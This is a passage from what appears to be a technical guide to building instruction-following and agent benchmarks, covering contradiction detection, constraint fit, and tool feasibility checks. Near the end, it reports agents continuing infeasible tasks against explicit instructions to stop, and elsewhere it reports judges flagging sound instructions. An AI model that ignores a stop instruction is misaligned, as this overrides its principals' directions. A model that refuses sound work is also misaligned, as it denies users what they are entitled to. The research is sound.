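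However, the prompt allows a rejection only when at least one pair of constraints is mutually exclusive. In the example with 100 words and five paragraphs, no response can meet all the constraints, but any two of them can be met together, so a judge that follows the wording literally would have to pass it. The warning that tight word limits are not conflicts also encourages the judge to pass it. A better prompt would ask for the smallest group of constraints that cannot all be met, whatever its size.

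To measure the Filter's accuracy, annotators edited 400 instructions so that half of them contained a conflict. The Filter judged 79% to 80% of them correctly across three rounds of training. Its F1 score, which combines the share of conflicts it found with the share of flagged instructions that did contain a conflict, was 0.78 to 0.80. These figures imply that it missed about a fifth of the conflicts and rejected about a fifth of the sound instructions. The Filter is a frozen copy of the model in training, but it did not get better at spotting conflicts as that model got better at following instructions.

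The usefulness of such a judge depends on how many items are contradictory. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are. The judge removes 80 of them, along with 180 sound items, and about 3% of the surviving items are defective. That is tolerable if items are easy to generate. Now suppose that 940 of the 1,000 are contradictory, matching the 94% of ten-constraint draws that Vasileva's generator rejected. If the judge's error rates stay the same, 188 contradictory items and 48 sound ones survive, so 80% of the filtered benchmark is defective. The actual share would probably be lower, because items with several conflicts are easier to catch, but mechanical prevention should still come first.

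Even an imperfect filter can help. When Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the Filter, it scored 45% on CFBench, another instruction-following benchmark. That was 6 points lower than with the Filter and 2 points lower than before training. SEIF rewards the writer for instructions that the other model fails to follow, so without a filter, an impossible instruction gets the same reward as a hard one. The same problem applies to any generator that searches for items on which models fail.

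### How well models detect planted conflicts

ConInstruct examines LLM judges in more detail. It starts with 100 handwritten seed instructions for six tasks, such as writing an email or planning a trip. GPT-4o expanded each with six types of constraint: content, keyword, phrase, length, format and style. The expanded instructions average 139 words. For each one, GPT-4o then wrote new constraints that contradict existing ones. Six of the nine targeted types of conflict are within one type of constraint, such as two incompatible length limits. The other three are between keywords and phrases, phrases and content, and phrases and style.

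Two annotators corrected the instructions and conflicts, and a third reviewed them. They revised anything ambiguous, such as "150–200 words" against "must be brief", because a brief email has no defined length. Adding one conflict at a time to the end of an instruction produced the 864 test cases. The judge is prompted to explain its reasoning and then answer yes or no to whether the constraints conflict.

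The published results are F1 scores for each type of conflict. A single F1 score does not distinguish missed conflicts from false alarms, and a benchmark builder needs to know both. Here they can be recovered. The test for every type uses the same 100 conflict-free instructions, so a model's number of false alarms, f, is the same throughout. If a model finds h of n conflicts, then

F1 = 2h / (h + n + f)

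Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 88.5% on five of the nine types. It would get this score if it found all 100 conflicts of each of those types and raised 26 false alarms. Assuming the same 26 false alarms also reproduces its other four scores. The table gives the results of this calculation for six models.

| Judge | Average F1 | False alarms on sound instructions | Conflicts found, all types | Length | Format | Keyword and phrase | Phrase and style |
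|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5% | 8% | 92% | 94% | 85% | 94% | 83% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.6% | 9% | 86% | 90% | 90% | 47% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 84.9% | 13% | 85% | 89% | 75% | 68% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.1% | 2% | 64% | 66% | 47% | 25% | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.1% | 72% | 99% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

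Models with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. Qwen2.5-32B rarely raised a false alarm but missed over a third of the conflicts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro found nearly all of them but flagged almost every instruction. The two Claude models are less than a point apart on average, but the newer one flagged nearly three times as many sound instructions. Some of those flags may have been correct, since GPT-4o wrote the "conflict-free" instructions and the annotators may have missed a conflict. All of these models are at least a year old, and current ones probably do better.

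Several models had trouble detecting conflicts between a keyword and a phrase, although these are among the easiest conflicts to prove. In a typical case, one constraint bans the word "unforgettable" and another requires an opening phrase that contains it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed more than half of these conflicts. A text search would find every one, so a builder should not rely on a language model to detect them.

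The low scores on phrase and style may instead arise because some of these conflicts are debatable. One pair requires a text for laypersons to include a sentence about a stochastic process with a "Markovian property", but a writer could include the sentence and then explain it. Under SEIF's rule, this pair is difficult but not contradictory, so a judge that answers "no conflict" is arguably right. Benchmark builders have to define a contradiction before they measure how well a judge finds contradictions.

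Models also detect conflicts more often when an instruction contains several. Qwen2.5-32B identified nearly all the instructions with more than two conflicts, although models with fewer than 7 billion parameters still missed many. This is roughly what chance predicts, since a judge that detects each conflict 64% of the time, independently, will detect at least one of three 95% of the time. The contradictory items that a judge misses will therefore mostly have a single conflict, often a subtle one.

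The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In another experiment, the models had to carry out consistent instructions and ask for clarification of inconsistent ones. GPT-4o then caught 96% of single conflicts, but it also objected to 40% of the consistent instructions, three times its rate on the plain yes-or-no question. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, false alarms rose from 9% to 28%. Without such a prompt, GPT-4o mentioned the problem in only a few per cent of cases with one or two conflicts and otherwise simply answered. A benchmark builder therefore cannot rely on the models under test to report contradictions.

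### A detector that reads internal states

A judge can also use a language model's internal activations. In *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, called ELCD, to read the activations of an open-weight model. ELCD computes a single number, the energy, from the activations for the last token of a response and the average activations over the whole response. Training lowers the energy for responses that obey the system's rules and raises it for those that break a rule when a user's instruction conflicts with it. ELCD flags any response whose energy is above a chosen threshold.

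With Mistral-7B and a threshold that catches 95% of violations, ELCD raised false alarms on 2.67% of compliant responses. This rate rose to 16.59% on kinds of task ELCD was not trained on. Someone building a benchmark with new constraint types should expect a rate closer to 16.59%.

More importantly, ELCD detects responses that break a rule, whereas a benchmark builder needs to find instructions that contradict each other. If the system prompt requires English and the user asks for French, ELCD treats an English reply as normal, even though the instructions conflict. ELCD also needs a finished response and access to the model's activations. These requirements are reasonable for checking replies before delivery, which is what Ma and colleagues designed it to do. For screening a benchmark, it could at most flag items for closer review.

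### Measuring a check by planting conflicts

Published error rates may not apply to a benchmark with different constraints, but a builder can measure the rates directly by planting known conflicts. The builder starts with a sample of items known to be satisfiable, ideally because each has a witness run, then adds a contradictory constraint to half of them and runs the check on all of them. The check's detection rate, r, is the share of planted conflicts it finds, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of unaltered items it flags.

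In a test set for judges that detect contradictions, the conflict-free half also needs an added constraint, one compatible with the rest of the instruction. ConInstruct left its conflict-free instructions unchanged and added a conflicting constraint at the end of each of the others, so a judge could do well just by flagging instructions whose last sentence looks added. Shuffling the constraints removes this positional clue.

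The planted contradictions should cover the likely failures of each check. A list of forbidden pairs will miss any pair that isn't on it and every conflict that needs three constraints. Counting should find all the numerical conflicts and none of the others. For LLM judges, near misses are the most informative. Five paragraphs of at least 30 words are impossible within a 149-word limit but possible within 150, so a judge that gives the same answer for both limits isn't doing the arithmetic. An observed detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 200 planted contradictions and about 8 with 100.

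The two rates also allow an estimate of how many contradictions the generator produces. If the check flags a share g of all the generated items, the true share of contradictory items is

u = (g − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a judge with r = 0.8 and f = 0.2 flags 26% of the items. The corrected estimate is (0.26 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or 10%, so the uncorrected figure would make the generator look more than twice as bad as it is.

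The accuracy of this estimate depends on the planted conflicts being as hard to find as the real ones. Conflicts written on purpose tend to be obvious, while those a generator produces by accident can be obscure, like the one in Vasileva's pool between a ban on digits and a word count that must appear as a numeral. If the planted conflicts are easier to find, r is too high and the estimate of u is too low. Adding accidental conflicts that reviewers found in earlier batches makes the test more realistic.

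### Constraints (a) and (b) of the flight item

In the flight item, constraint (a) is to ask the user before booking, and (b) is to finish without contacting the user. Counting the required calls to `ask_user` shows that they conflict, because on the stricter reading (a) requires at least one and (b) requires zero.

A builder who knew only that the five constraints conflict could find the conflicting ones by removing one at a time. Without (a), the other four are compatible as worded, so the builder puts (a) back. The same happens with (b). Without (c), the voucher rule, the conflict remains, so (c) stays out. Testing (d) and then (e) gives the same result as (c). After five tests, only (a) and (b) are left.

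On the lenient reading, an agent can obey both constraints by booking nothing, so a judge given only the constraints should pass them. Adding the request creates a conflict, because the request requires a booking, (a) requires a question for any booking, and (b) forbids the question. These three form a minimal conflicting set, and as with the word limits, no two of them conflict. The joint test should therefore always include the request.

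The obvious repair is to delete (a) or (b), but the choice affects (d), which tells the agent to notify the user if the flight is cancelled. (d) is compatible with (b) only because no flight is ever cancelled. If the builder keeps (b) and later adds a cancellation so that (d) has some effect, (d) will require the agent to contact the user, which (b) forbids. An item therefore needs another check for contradictions after any change, even one that fixes a different defect.

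## Checking that a constraint fits the scenario

A set of constraints can be free of contradictions and still include one that does not fit the scenario. The table lists five ways this can happen, with example constraints that a generator might add to a request to book a flight.

| Problem | Example | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint concerns another kind of output | "Include a Python function definition" | Agents lose a point, or spoil the result to earn it |
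| Its condition never arises | "If the payment is declined, try another card", where no payment ever fails | Free point |
| It refers to a step or file that the scenario lacks | "Follow the attached travel policy", with no policy attached | Agents lose a point, or guess |
| The starting data already meet it | "Set the meal preference to vegetarian", when the profile already has this setting | Free point |
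| Agents comply without being told | "Be polite to the user" | Free point |

The free points are easy to overlook, because nobody complains about a check that every agent passes.

### SEQUOR's filters

Canaverde and colleagues faced this problem on a large scale because they moved constraints from old conversations into new ones. Their benchmark, SEQUOR, tests whether a chat model keeps obeying constraints through 50 turns, each with a new task. A language model extracted the constraints from a public set of one million real conversations. The researchers removed non-English, duplicate and offensive constraints, then filtered the rest for relevance, non-triviality and agreement between three language-model judges (GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.7).

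**Relevance.** The researchers paired each constraint with 100 randomly chosen tasks, and each judge answered four questions about every pair:

1. Does the constraint actually restrict how the model writes its output?
2. Does it target a different question, topic or domain from the task?
3. Does it apply to the type of output that the task requires?
4. Is it a linguistic guideline, a style rule, a format specification or a number limitation?

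A constraint fits a task if the answer to question 2 is no and the other answers are yes. It passes only if every judge finds that it fits at least 70% of the tasks. A limit of 100 words passes easily, while a demand for a Python function fails. The answers to questions 1 and 4 barely change from task to task, so the matching depends on questions 2 and 3. Canaverde and colleagues call the constraints that pass "satisfiable", but none of the questions is about whether a response could meet the constraint.

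**Non-triviality.** Small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, answered 100 tasks without seeing any constraint. The judges then decided whether each answer met the constraint anyway. A constraint passes if every judge finds that at least 70% of the answers do not meet it. This should remove most bans on things that models rarely do, such as swearing, but it keeps "Don't use the word 'and'" because ordinary answers use that word often. Up to 30% of the answers can still meet a passing constraint by default, and the larger models being tested may have different habits. For example, "Present facts in bullet point form" passed, although many chat models often do this unasked.

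Models then answered 100 tasks under the constraint, and three judges independently decided whether each answer obeyed it. A constraint passed only if all three gave the same verdict on at least 70% of the tasks. This was meant to remove subjective constraints such as "Write a creative response", but the final pool still includes "Make the answer absurd and hilarious". Raw agreement is also high whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Three judges who answered yes at random 90% of the time would agree on 73% of the answers, which is enough to pass.

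An impossible constraint could pass all three filters, because none of them requires that at least one answer comply. For example, "Answer in one word of at least three sentences" is a format rule that applies to almost any question. It is not trivial, because no ordinary answer meets it, and the judges would all agree that no answer obeys it.

For conversations with several constraints at once, Canaverde and colleagues drew triples from their final pool of 1,446 constraints and tested them in two stages. Judges first read each triple alongside 100 tasks. A triple passed only if, for at least 70% of the tasks, all the judges agreed that one response could follow all three constraints. Models then wrote responses, and a triple was kept only if, for at least 70% of the tasks, every judge accepted some response as meeting all three constraints. This left 948 triples.

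The test of triples is much stronger evidence than the filters for single constraints because it requires actual successes. In a separate experiment, the judges wrongly accepted fewer than 2% of the answers that models had written to break a constraint. But they also rejected 9% to 15% of the answers written to obey one, so the unanimity rule probably discarded many sound triples.

### What a 70% threshold lets through

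A constraint can pass the relevance filter even if it does not fit 30% of the tasks. SEQUOR draws constraints from its pool at random and can keep one in force for all 50 turns, so such a constraint would be out of place in about 15 of them. Even a constraint that fits 99% of tasks has only a 60% chance of fitting every turn. The threshold also applies to each judge separately, so if each of the three judges rejects the constraint for a different 30 of the 100 tasks, only 10 tasks remain that all three accept.

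Some of the surviving triples contain constraints that may not fit their scenarios. One has a rule to write "Okay here is what you requested" instead of apologising. That presumably made sense to a user whose assistant kept apologising, but in a new conversation about someone's daily routine there may be nothing to apologise for. A judge must then either treat the rule as met or count the missing phrase as a violation. Another triple forbids numbering "every task, subtask or phase", though many answers will contain none of these.

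A threshold suits SEQUOR because its constraints have to apply across many changes of topic. If a benchmark uses a constraint in only one item, the builder needs to know whether it fits that item. Checking that single pair takes three assessments, one from each of three judges, compared with 300 per constraint in the relevance filter. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a study of how role-play affects instruction following, uses this kind of check and replaces any sampled constraint that is incompatible with its task with a compatible one. This preserves the number of constraints per item but makes constraints that fit few tasks rarer.

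Filtering constraints by their average fit across random tasks also discards good ones. Requiring a Python function makes sense in a programming task but not in most others. Most rules for agents are similarly specific because they concern particular tools, files and events, so this filter would reject nearly all of them.

### Matching rules to events, steps and branches

For an agent, the builder has to compare each rule with what can happen during the run. The builder first lists the reachable events, those that occur in at least one trace in R. These events can come from the starting data, tool results (including errors), the user's messages, scheduled changes or the agent's own actions.

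**Conditional rules.** A rule of the form "if X happens, do Y" needs a reachable trace in which X happens. X can depend on the input or, as Qi and colleagues note, on the model's own behaviour. If the starting data trigger the condition, every agent faces it. But a rule about table formatting affects only agents that make a table, so an agent can avoid the rule by never making one, and different agents' scores then cover different rules.

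An ordering rule such as "do A before B" is useful only if the task involves both steps and an agent could do them in the wrong order. In the flight item, "search before booking" adds nothing, because an agent can't tell which flight is cheapest until it has searched. "Ask the user before booking" does restrict the agent, since `book_flight` works whether or not the agent has asked.

A limit on tool use has to be tight enough to affect what agents do. A cap of 50 searches changes nothing if agents never make more than three. The benchmark builder can check this by counting the searches agents make in runs without the cap.

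If the user's goal changes during the run, a constraint may apply to only one branch of the scenario. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents whose goals change partway through, uses a prompt that links each constraint to an instruction, with a confidence rating and a reason. For conditional changes, the prompt also separates default-branch constraints from alternative-branch ones. The check fails if a constraint has no matching instruction or several links have low confidence, and the output then names the construction step to redo.

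Such a check shows that an instruction covers the constraint, but not that a run will reach the branch where the constraint applies. Suppose the user wants the cheapest flight, or a train if every flight costs more than €200. If the fares are fixed, only one branch can occur, and a rule about the other never applies. The builder can fix this by making two versions of the starting data, one for each branch.

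Even carefully built items often include rules that they give no chance to test. In Harness-IF, Huang and colleagues gave coding agents 25 to 35 rules per item, but each item created a chance to test only 10 to 27 of them. Of the 302 rules used across 60 items, 46 never received a verdict. Even among the rules they treated as applicable, 2,320 of 40,104 verdicts (6%) were "no opportunity". Some of these arose when one missing file made several rules fail at once, because Huang and colleagues counted only one of those failures. They left all "no opportunity" verdicts out of the score, so untested rules do little harm. Such rules are also arguably realistic, since a real project's instructions include many that are irrelevant to any given job.

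Harness-IF also excludes a rule if at least half of the agents fail to produce the file or other output needed to test it. This is riskier because, if the task calls for that output, the agents may be at fault for not producing it, and the benchmark then loses a hard but fair rule.

### Running the item without the constraint

It is hard to tell by reading whether agents would obey a constraint even if it weren't stated. The builder can find out by running the item with and without the constraint and applying the same checker to both sets of runs.

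| Compliance without the constraint | Compliance with it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The constraint is vacuous |
| Low | High | The constraint changes what agents do |
| Low | Low | It is too hard, impossible or out of place, or the checker is faulty |
| High | Low | The wording misleads agents |

A few runs are not enough to measure a default precisely. Even if ten out of ten runs comply, the true compliance rate could still be about 74%. Using several models also helps, because their defaults differ.

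Huang and colleagues withheld rules from nine models and labelled a rule when at least five of the models agreed. Of the 287 rules labelled this way, the models' default behaviour already matched 106 (37%), went against 170 and was neutral on 11.

The researchers then compared 12 models' overall scores with their scores on rules that oppose the defaults. They used earlier curation to label some rules that the experiment had not settled. Every model scored lower on the opposing rules than overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 points (5.8 on average). The opposing rules account for about half of the verdicts in the overall score, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is roughly 12 points. The best model stayed first, but three pairs of adjacent models swapped places in the ranking.

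An LLM judge contributed to 87% of the verdicts, and a second judge agreed with it on only 62% of a sample. But the gap between the overall score and the score on opposing rules does not depend on the judge. The gap was 13 points on rules that programs checked, though these were a different mix of rules.

Agents' default behavior changes as new models appear, so a constraint that tests something today may be vacuous in a year. Some constraints are worth including even if agents already follow them, such as a ban on deleting customer records. The builder can report these separately so they don't raise the main score.

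### Testing the starting state

If the starting data already meet a constraint, the builder can discover this without running an agent. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, generated training tasks for tool-using agents in simulated software systems. Each task has a starting state, s₀, and a set of programs that check whether the agent has met the requirements. For tasks that require a change to the data, they first apply the target conditions to s₀. If s₀ already meets a target, they regenerate or revise it, so that an agent has to change something to succeed. In symbols, a target cⱼ is acceptable only if

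vⱼ(s₀) = 0

The test takes almost no extra work because the checkers already exist. For a prohibition, the builder has to reverse the test and confirm that the rule holds at the start. For example, if agents must keep an account balance above €100 but the balance starts at €80, every agent has broken the rule before doing anything.

Some targets are unmet at the start but are later met without any action by the agent, such as a reservation that the system confirms automatically after an hour. A run in which the agent does nothing will reveal these.

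### Finding the cause of a failed criterion

Other misfits become apparent only when an agent attempts the task and fails, and the builder then has to tell a bad constraint from a weak agent. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, developed a procedure for this. They used real public files to generate office tasks for 65 occupations. Each task has a request, reference files and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the finished work, with 42 criteria on average. An agent that sees only the request, the files and its tools does the work, and a language model scores the result against each criterion. For every criterion without full marks, a further prompt assigns one or more causes:

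- **Agent:** the criterion is fair, but the agent did not meet it.
- **Rubric:** the criterion conflicts with the files, misreads the request, or is ambiguous or too strict.
- **Task:** the scenario is inconsistent, for example because the request refers to content that the files lack.

In one of the published tasks, an engineer must calculate how far a guard has to be from a machine's moving parts. One criterion requires an answer of about 34.76 inches, which follows from the stopping times and the formula in the files. If the agent's workbook gives a different distance, the error is the agent's. The rubric would be wrong if the criterion relied on a different formula, and the task would be flawed if the files contained no stopping times.

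The prompt tells the model to restate the criterion as something observable, find the part of the request or files that supports it, and check the scorer's explanation against the actual work. If the cause of a failure is still unclear, the model must attribute the failure to the criterion when the files can't support the requirement, and to the agent when the requirement is fair and clearly supported.

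Only rubric and task faults lead to repairs. The repair prompt includes instructions to make the smallest change that removes the fault, leave the real files unchanged, and recheck every criterion that depends on an altered file. The revised task then goes through the same test. If the same criterion still has a rubric or task fault after three rounds, the procedure discards the task and builds a new one.

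Before any repairs, the average task had 1.66 rubric faults and 0.92 task faults, which together affected at most about 6% of its criteria. Even this many faults would make an all-or-nothing score unreliable, because if they were spread randomly across tasks, only about 8% of tasks would have none. After three rounds of repairs, the average was zero.

The procedure accepts a task only when it finds no more faults, so the zero does not show how many faults it overlooked. One model, GLM-5.2, wrote the tasks, attempted them, scored the results and assigned the causes, so it could repeat the same misreading at every step. A repair might also make a demanding criterion easier, although the prompt specifies that the new version should be worth testing. More importantly for vacuous constraints, Zhu, Liu and colleagues examine only the criteria that the agent failed, so their procedure can't find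 one that gives every agent a point regardless of what it does.

### Constraint (d) of the flight item

Constraint (d) requires the agent to notify the user if the flight is cancelled. A judge who reads it alongside the request would probably approve it, because cancellations are obviously related to flights. The constraint would fail SEQUOR's four-question check, but only because it isn't about language, style, format or numbers.

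The reachable events are search results, a response to the agent's booking and replies from the user, and none of these cancels a flight. Runs with and without the instruction would therefore get the same verdict on (d).

The simplest repair is to delete (d). The builder could instead keep (d) and add a cancellation after the booking, but this requires other changes. The run must continue long enough for the agent to learn of the cancellation, and the builder must remove (b) because it forbids the notice. The cancellation also undoes the booking, so the builder must decide whether the agent should book another flight and adjust v₀, the checker for the request, to match.

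An agent that never books a flight would not trigger the cancellation, so (d) should not count in its score. The builder should also keep a version of the item without a cancellation, where the correct behaviour is to send no notice. Otherwise, an agent that always reports a cancellation would pass.

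## Checking that the available tools permit compliance

A constraint can suit its scenario but be impossible to follow with the available tools. To check for this, the benchmark builder can search for a sequence of permitted tool calls that, from the starting data, completes the request without breaking any constraint.

### Feasibility as a search

Each call takes the scenario from one state to the next:

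s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → … → s_H

Here s₀ is the starting data and H is the number of calls. The item is feasible if at least one such path succeeds.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, applied this idea to 500 websites that a language model had generated for training web agents. Their search tries every available action from the starting state, then every action from each resulting state, and so on up to a step limit, skipping states it has already visited. If it reaches a state that meets the task's completion condition, it returns the path. It found a path for only 48.6% of the tasks. Simple rules, such as a check for dead links, took half a minute per website and raised the share to 53.2%. Language-model checks and repairs took 18 minutes per website and raised it to 94.8%.

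People completed only 36.9% of the unrepaired tasks, a smaller share than the search found a path for. Ordinary mistakes may explain part of the gap, but the search also ignores the instruction. It tries actions until the completion condition holds, so it can find a path that someone reading the instruction would have no reason to take.

The number of possible call sequences grows quickly with their length. With ten possible calls at each step, there are ten million sequences of seven calls. Skipping visited states helps, but when there are constraints on the trace, two paths can lead to the same data even though only one has used up its permitted searches. The state therefore has to record whatever the constraints depend on, which in the flight item includes the number of searches so far and whether the agent has asked the user. Recording the whole history would also be correct, but then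 no two paths would reach the same state, so none could be skipped.

If the search stops at its step limit, it rules out only solutions within that limit. If it runs out of new states first, the item is impossible, at least with the argument values it tried. If someone has written the tools' effects as formulas, a logic solver like the one in *MANTRA* can look for a solution without running the tools.

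### Four checks, from cheap to costly

Many defects come to light without a full search. For each action that the request or a constraint requires, the builder can ask:

1. Does a tool for it exist?
2. Does the tool accept the needed argument?
3. Can the agent obtain the value of that argument?
4. Does a forbidden call block the only route?

The builder can answer the first two questions from the tool descriptions alone. For the third, the builder starts with a set containing the values in the request and those the user would supply, then adds the outputs of every tool whose inputs are already in the set, repeating this until nothing new appears. If a required value is still missing, an agent could only guess it. This method is fast because it ignores side effects, so it can pass an infeasible item, such as one where the first call deletes a record that the second call needs.

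Authors easily overlook the third question because they know things the agent doesn't, such as a customer's ID number. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) checks its benchmark by replaying each reference solution using only inputs the agent can see. *CrossEnv* (2026), a method for generating tasks that span several systems, plans the starting data and the reference actions together. Every record an action needs must exist at the start or come from an earlier action.

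For the fourth question, the builder removes only the calls that the constraint forbids and searches again. Some tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in customer-management software, forbid a tool only with particular arguments, so deleting the whole tool could make a feasible item look infeasible.

The set of available tools can also depend on the software that runs the agent. In the setup that *CRM-Agent-Bench* examines, a router selects the agent's tools based on the request. In 926 of 2,176 runs (43%), the agent never received any of the tools on the task's restricted list, so it could not misuse them. A router could also withhold a tool that the agent needs, so the builder should check which tools the agent actually receives.

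The most demanding check is to carry out a complete solution using only the agent's own tools, which produces a witness run. In the benchmark from *A Decade in a Day* (2026), which tests agents on desktop software, the model that writes a task may build the reference result with a programming library, while the agent has to use the application itself. The reference therefore doesn't prove that the agent could produce the same result, and the builders screen for feasibility separately. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) avoids this problem because its reference solver can call only the functions that the agent has.

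### Writing the instruction first

Most generators write the instruction first and then work out which tool calls would fulfil it. The requests tend to resemble what people want, but the available tools may not be able to fulfil them, as the 48.6% figure shows. *AgentOmnia* (2026) addresses this by writing a task specification first and then building the data, tools and scoring criteria around it.

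Another approach is to test the finished item with agents. *CrossEnv* keeps a task only if the reference actions succeed and at least two of five independent agent attempts also succeed. This removes many infeasible tasks, but also many hard ones. If an agent solves a task 30% of the time, the task has a 53% chance of failing the filter. At a 10% success rate, the chance is 92%. *SearchArt* (2026), which generates research questions for search agents, handles this better by sending questions that the agent never answers correctly to a stronger check instead of discarding them immediately.

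### Starting from a sequence of calls

Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller (2025) reverse the order in *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents*. Their generator, RandomWorld, first builds a chain of tool calls that is certain to run and then has a language model describe it as a task. Each tool input and output has a type, such as a month name or a price. RandomWorld samples the values the user will supply and adds a tool only if the values so far include the types its inputs need. It then removes any call that doesn't contribute to the final result, samples replacements, and continues until the chain has the planned length, between two and eight calls in their experiments. The second and third checks therefore hold by construction.

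A language model then writes the instruction. It sees variable names in place of the tools' outputs, so it can't give away the answer. The instruction can still be too vague to follow. Sullivan and colleagues give the example of "perform a series of arithmetic operations" for a chain of several calculator calls.

To catch such cases, GPT-4o tries to reach the goal from the instruction, with everything else made as easy as possible. It gets only the tools it needs, in the order it needs them, with descriptions and examples of their inputs and outputs, and doesn't have to log in to anything. If it fails, the researchers discard the item. About 60% of candidates survived the whole process, which also removed duplicate chains.

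A success here is good evidence, because adding irrelevant tools later cannot remove an existing way to complete the task. A failure is weaker evidence, and Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may discard tasks that are merely too hard for GPT-4o. *ToolSpace* (2026), another generator that starts with the tool calls, keeps a task only if rerunning its chain of calls from the starting data passes every check. This confirms that the chain and the checkers agree, but not that the instruction gives an agent enough information to find the chain.

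Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, also start from tool sequences, to extend τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Their method, TASTE, learns which tools plausibly follow one another from sampled sequences that a language model has labelled plausible or implausible. It counts how often each group of three consecutive tools appears under each label, then favours groups that are common in plausible sequences and rare in implausible ones. After 3,000 rounds, 86.7% of its sequences passed the plausibility check, compared with 6.7% when it picked tools at random.

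From a pool of 2,000 sequences, TASTE selects a varied subset, and a language model invents a user, a request and database records for each. Every task then goes through six checks, and the process stops at the first failure:

1. Every argument has a value.
2. The records that the calls refer to exist.
3. The starting data fit the database's format.
4. The calls run successfully.
5. A language model finds the instructions consistent with the company's policy.
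6. A verifier agent completes the task in conversation with a simulated user.

The verifier receives the correct calls as hints, but in shuffled order and with at least 30% of each call's arguments hidden, so it can't copy the solution and has to get the missing values from the user or the database.

Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on 136 older tasks, 17 of which were known to be invalid. It accepted 75% of the valid airline tasks and 83% of the valid retail ones. It accepted none of the eight invalid airline tasks and, judging by its published precision of 0.97, two of the nine invalid retail tasks. They conclude that a task that passes is almost certainly valid but, as with SEIF's Filter, this depends on how many candidates are invalid. At the same error rates, about 21% of the accepted retail tasks would be invalid if half of the candidates were. Nine invalid tasks are too few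 to estimate the error rate reliably, though, and the five earlier checks should remove many invalid candidates. More reassuringly, Keren and colleagues examined the 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and found all of them valid.

The chain of calls proves that the request is feasible, but in an instruction-following benchmark, a constraint added afterwards may forbid one of those calls. The generator should either pick constraints that the chain already satisfies or search for a new chain.

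### What a fixed sequence leaves out

A fixed list of calls has no branches, so for a conditional request, such as the earlier one for a flight or a train, it records only the branch that the starting data trigger. TASTE's sequences also contain at least one call, which excludes requests that an agent should decline without calling a tool. Because every item begins with calls that work, this approach never tests what an agent does when its tools can't fulfill the request.

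Short, ordinary requests also become rare. The correct sequences in TASTE's airline tasks average 11.4 calls, compared with 2.8 in the original benchmark, and some requests seem to exist only to justify the calls. In one retail task, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time claiming to have closed the previous list by accident. Very unusual requests are rare too, because the plausibility check removes sequences that look odd and the selection step favours typical ones.

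Instruction-first generation has the opposite weakness, because authors tend to think of the same few situations. The 50 original airline tasks use only 30 distinct tool sequences, whereas each of TASTE's 50 tasks uses a different one. A benchmark could reasonably combine the two approaches.

### Removing tools on purpose

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* provides the most direct evidence on how well a builder can tell that a tool is indispensable. The study started with 2,327 tasks from four existing benchmarks, including τ-bench, each with a fixed set of tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the tasks, and the researchers listed the tools in each successful trace. They treated the tools common to all of these traces as critical:

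critical tools = tools(t₁) ∩ tools(t₂) ∩ … ∩ tools(tₙ)

Removing these tools produced 1,036 supposedly infeasible tasks.

Two annotators then examined a random sample of 283 and judged whether any remaining tool could replace the missing ones. They confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. Of the 15 errors, eight arose because an equivalent tool remained. In one of these, the researchers had removed a dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. The method compares tools by name, so if all three models choose the dictionary, perhaps out of a shared habit, it looks indispensable even though a search would have worked. In two other errors, the request already contained the value that the missing tool would have looked up. The annotators gave no clear reason for the remaining five.

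The study reports keeping only tasks that all three models had completed, including 107 of the 165 τ-bench tasks. That is hard to reconcile with the later evaluation, in which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each solved fewer than 20% of the original τ-bench tasks. The first runs probably used an easier setup or a looser definition of success. The discrepancy matters because a failed trace is weak evidence of which tools a task needs, although the annotators confirmed 28 of the 30 τ-bench tasks they examined.

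The study then tested nine models. The prompt instructed them to assess feasibility first, to reply with "STOP" if a required tool was missing, and not to use workarounds or answer from their own knowledge. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks and also lists τ-bench separately.

| Model | Original tasks solved | Infeasible tasks where it failed to stop | Same, τ-bench only |
|---|---|---|---|
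| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% | 97.2% |

On average, the models failed to stop on about half of the infeasible tasks, and the runs that continued used two to five times as many tokens as the runs that stopped. The two models that stopped most reliably also solved the fewest original tasks, so they may stop more readily on any task. An agent that always stopped would have a perfect score in the third column.

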